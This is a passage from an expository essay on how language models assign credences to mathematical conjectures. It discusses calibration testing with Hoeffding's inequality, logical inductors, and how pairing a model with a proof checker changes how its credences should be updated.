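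The charge is much harder to dismiss for famous open conjectures, because a model that agrees with the experts may only be reproducing their opinions from its training data.

Human mathematicians share many of these faults. They learn which conjectures to believe from teachers and papers, and people's probability judgements also depend on wording. The faults therefore do not disqualify a reasoner, but they are not harmless. A mathematician who notices that two statements are equivalent can correct both credences and remember the correction, whereas a model with fixed weights will repeat the mistake in its next conversation unless something in the prompt prevents it. Mathematicians also differ from one another, while a single popular model can give millions of people the same wrong credence.

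Logical inductors also fall somewhat short of the demand for a theorem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that their theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. The theory's guarantees concern the long run, so a logical inductor's credence in a particular conjecture could still be badly wrong next year.

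Statistics does provide one kind of bound for a language model. Suppose a tester draws 5,000 claims independently from a fixed source, checks them all and computes the model's average Brier score. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that this score is at least 0.02 away from the model's true average on that source is at most

2e^(−2 × 5,000 × 0.02²) = 2e^(−4) ≈ 0.04.

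Testing a language model on a finite set of settled claims gives a guarantee about its average performance on other claims from the same source. Logical induction gives no such guarantee after a finite test. The guarantee doesn't extend to open conjectures, because they are not a random sample from the source of the settled claims.

### Models with a proof checker

Combining a language model with a proof checker or code execution removes some of these problems. The model writes a proof or program, and the tool checks or runs it. When the tool gives an answer, the model's first guess no longer matters. Otherwise, the model's credence is still the best estimate available, and it can guide what to try next.

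Huang's theorem prover, an earlier design with a similar aim, uses credences to decide which possibilities to pursue. Its conclusions are sound only if it never gives a credence of 0 to a possibility it hasn't refuted. With a separate checker, a bad credence can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted. This is a considerable advantage when the credences come from a network that nobody fully understands.

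Pettigrew's rule suggests when to use the tool. Running a program that takes a second is worthwhile for almost any question that matters, but a month-long search for a proof might not be. To apply the rule, a model needs a good estimate of its chance of success before it starts. CALIBER takes a step towards this by training models to give an estimate before thinking. However, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about open conjectures were far too high.

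A valid proof still leaves doubt about whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose a reader had a credence of 0.8 in a conjecture, and is 95% sure that the formal version is correct. If the proof says nothing about the conjecture when the formal version is wrong, the reader's credence after the check should be

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99.

A search that finds nothing should also affect the credence, by an amount that depends on the model's forecasts. Let c be the credence in a conjecture before the search and c′ the credence after an unsuccessful one. If the checker makes no errors,

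c = P(proof found) + P(nothing found) × c′,

since finding a refutation would reduce the credence to 0. With c = 0.8, a 24% chance of a proof and a 12% chance of a refutation, nothing turns up 64% of the time, and c′ is (0.8 − 0.24)/0.64 = 0.875. If the model has overstated both chances sixfold, the right figure is only about 0.81. Overconfidence about its own ability can therefore distort a model's credence in the conjecture, even though the checker works perfectly. Testers can ask for all these numbers in separate conversations and see whether they fit the equation.

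The checker also supplies a growing list of proved sentences, like the one a logical inductor learns from, but a model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from that list. Developers could partly fix this by storing the results or retraining the model on them.

The tools also do little for a claim whose shortest proof is too long to find, and nothing directly for one that the axioms leave undecided. Two systems could agree on everything a checker has verified and still give credences of 0.6 and 0.95 to the same open conjecture. Coherence tests might reveal a fault in one of them, but both could pass them all. Nobody has a norm that a real system could follow to determine which credence is better.
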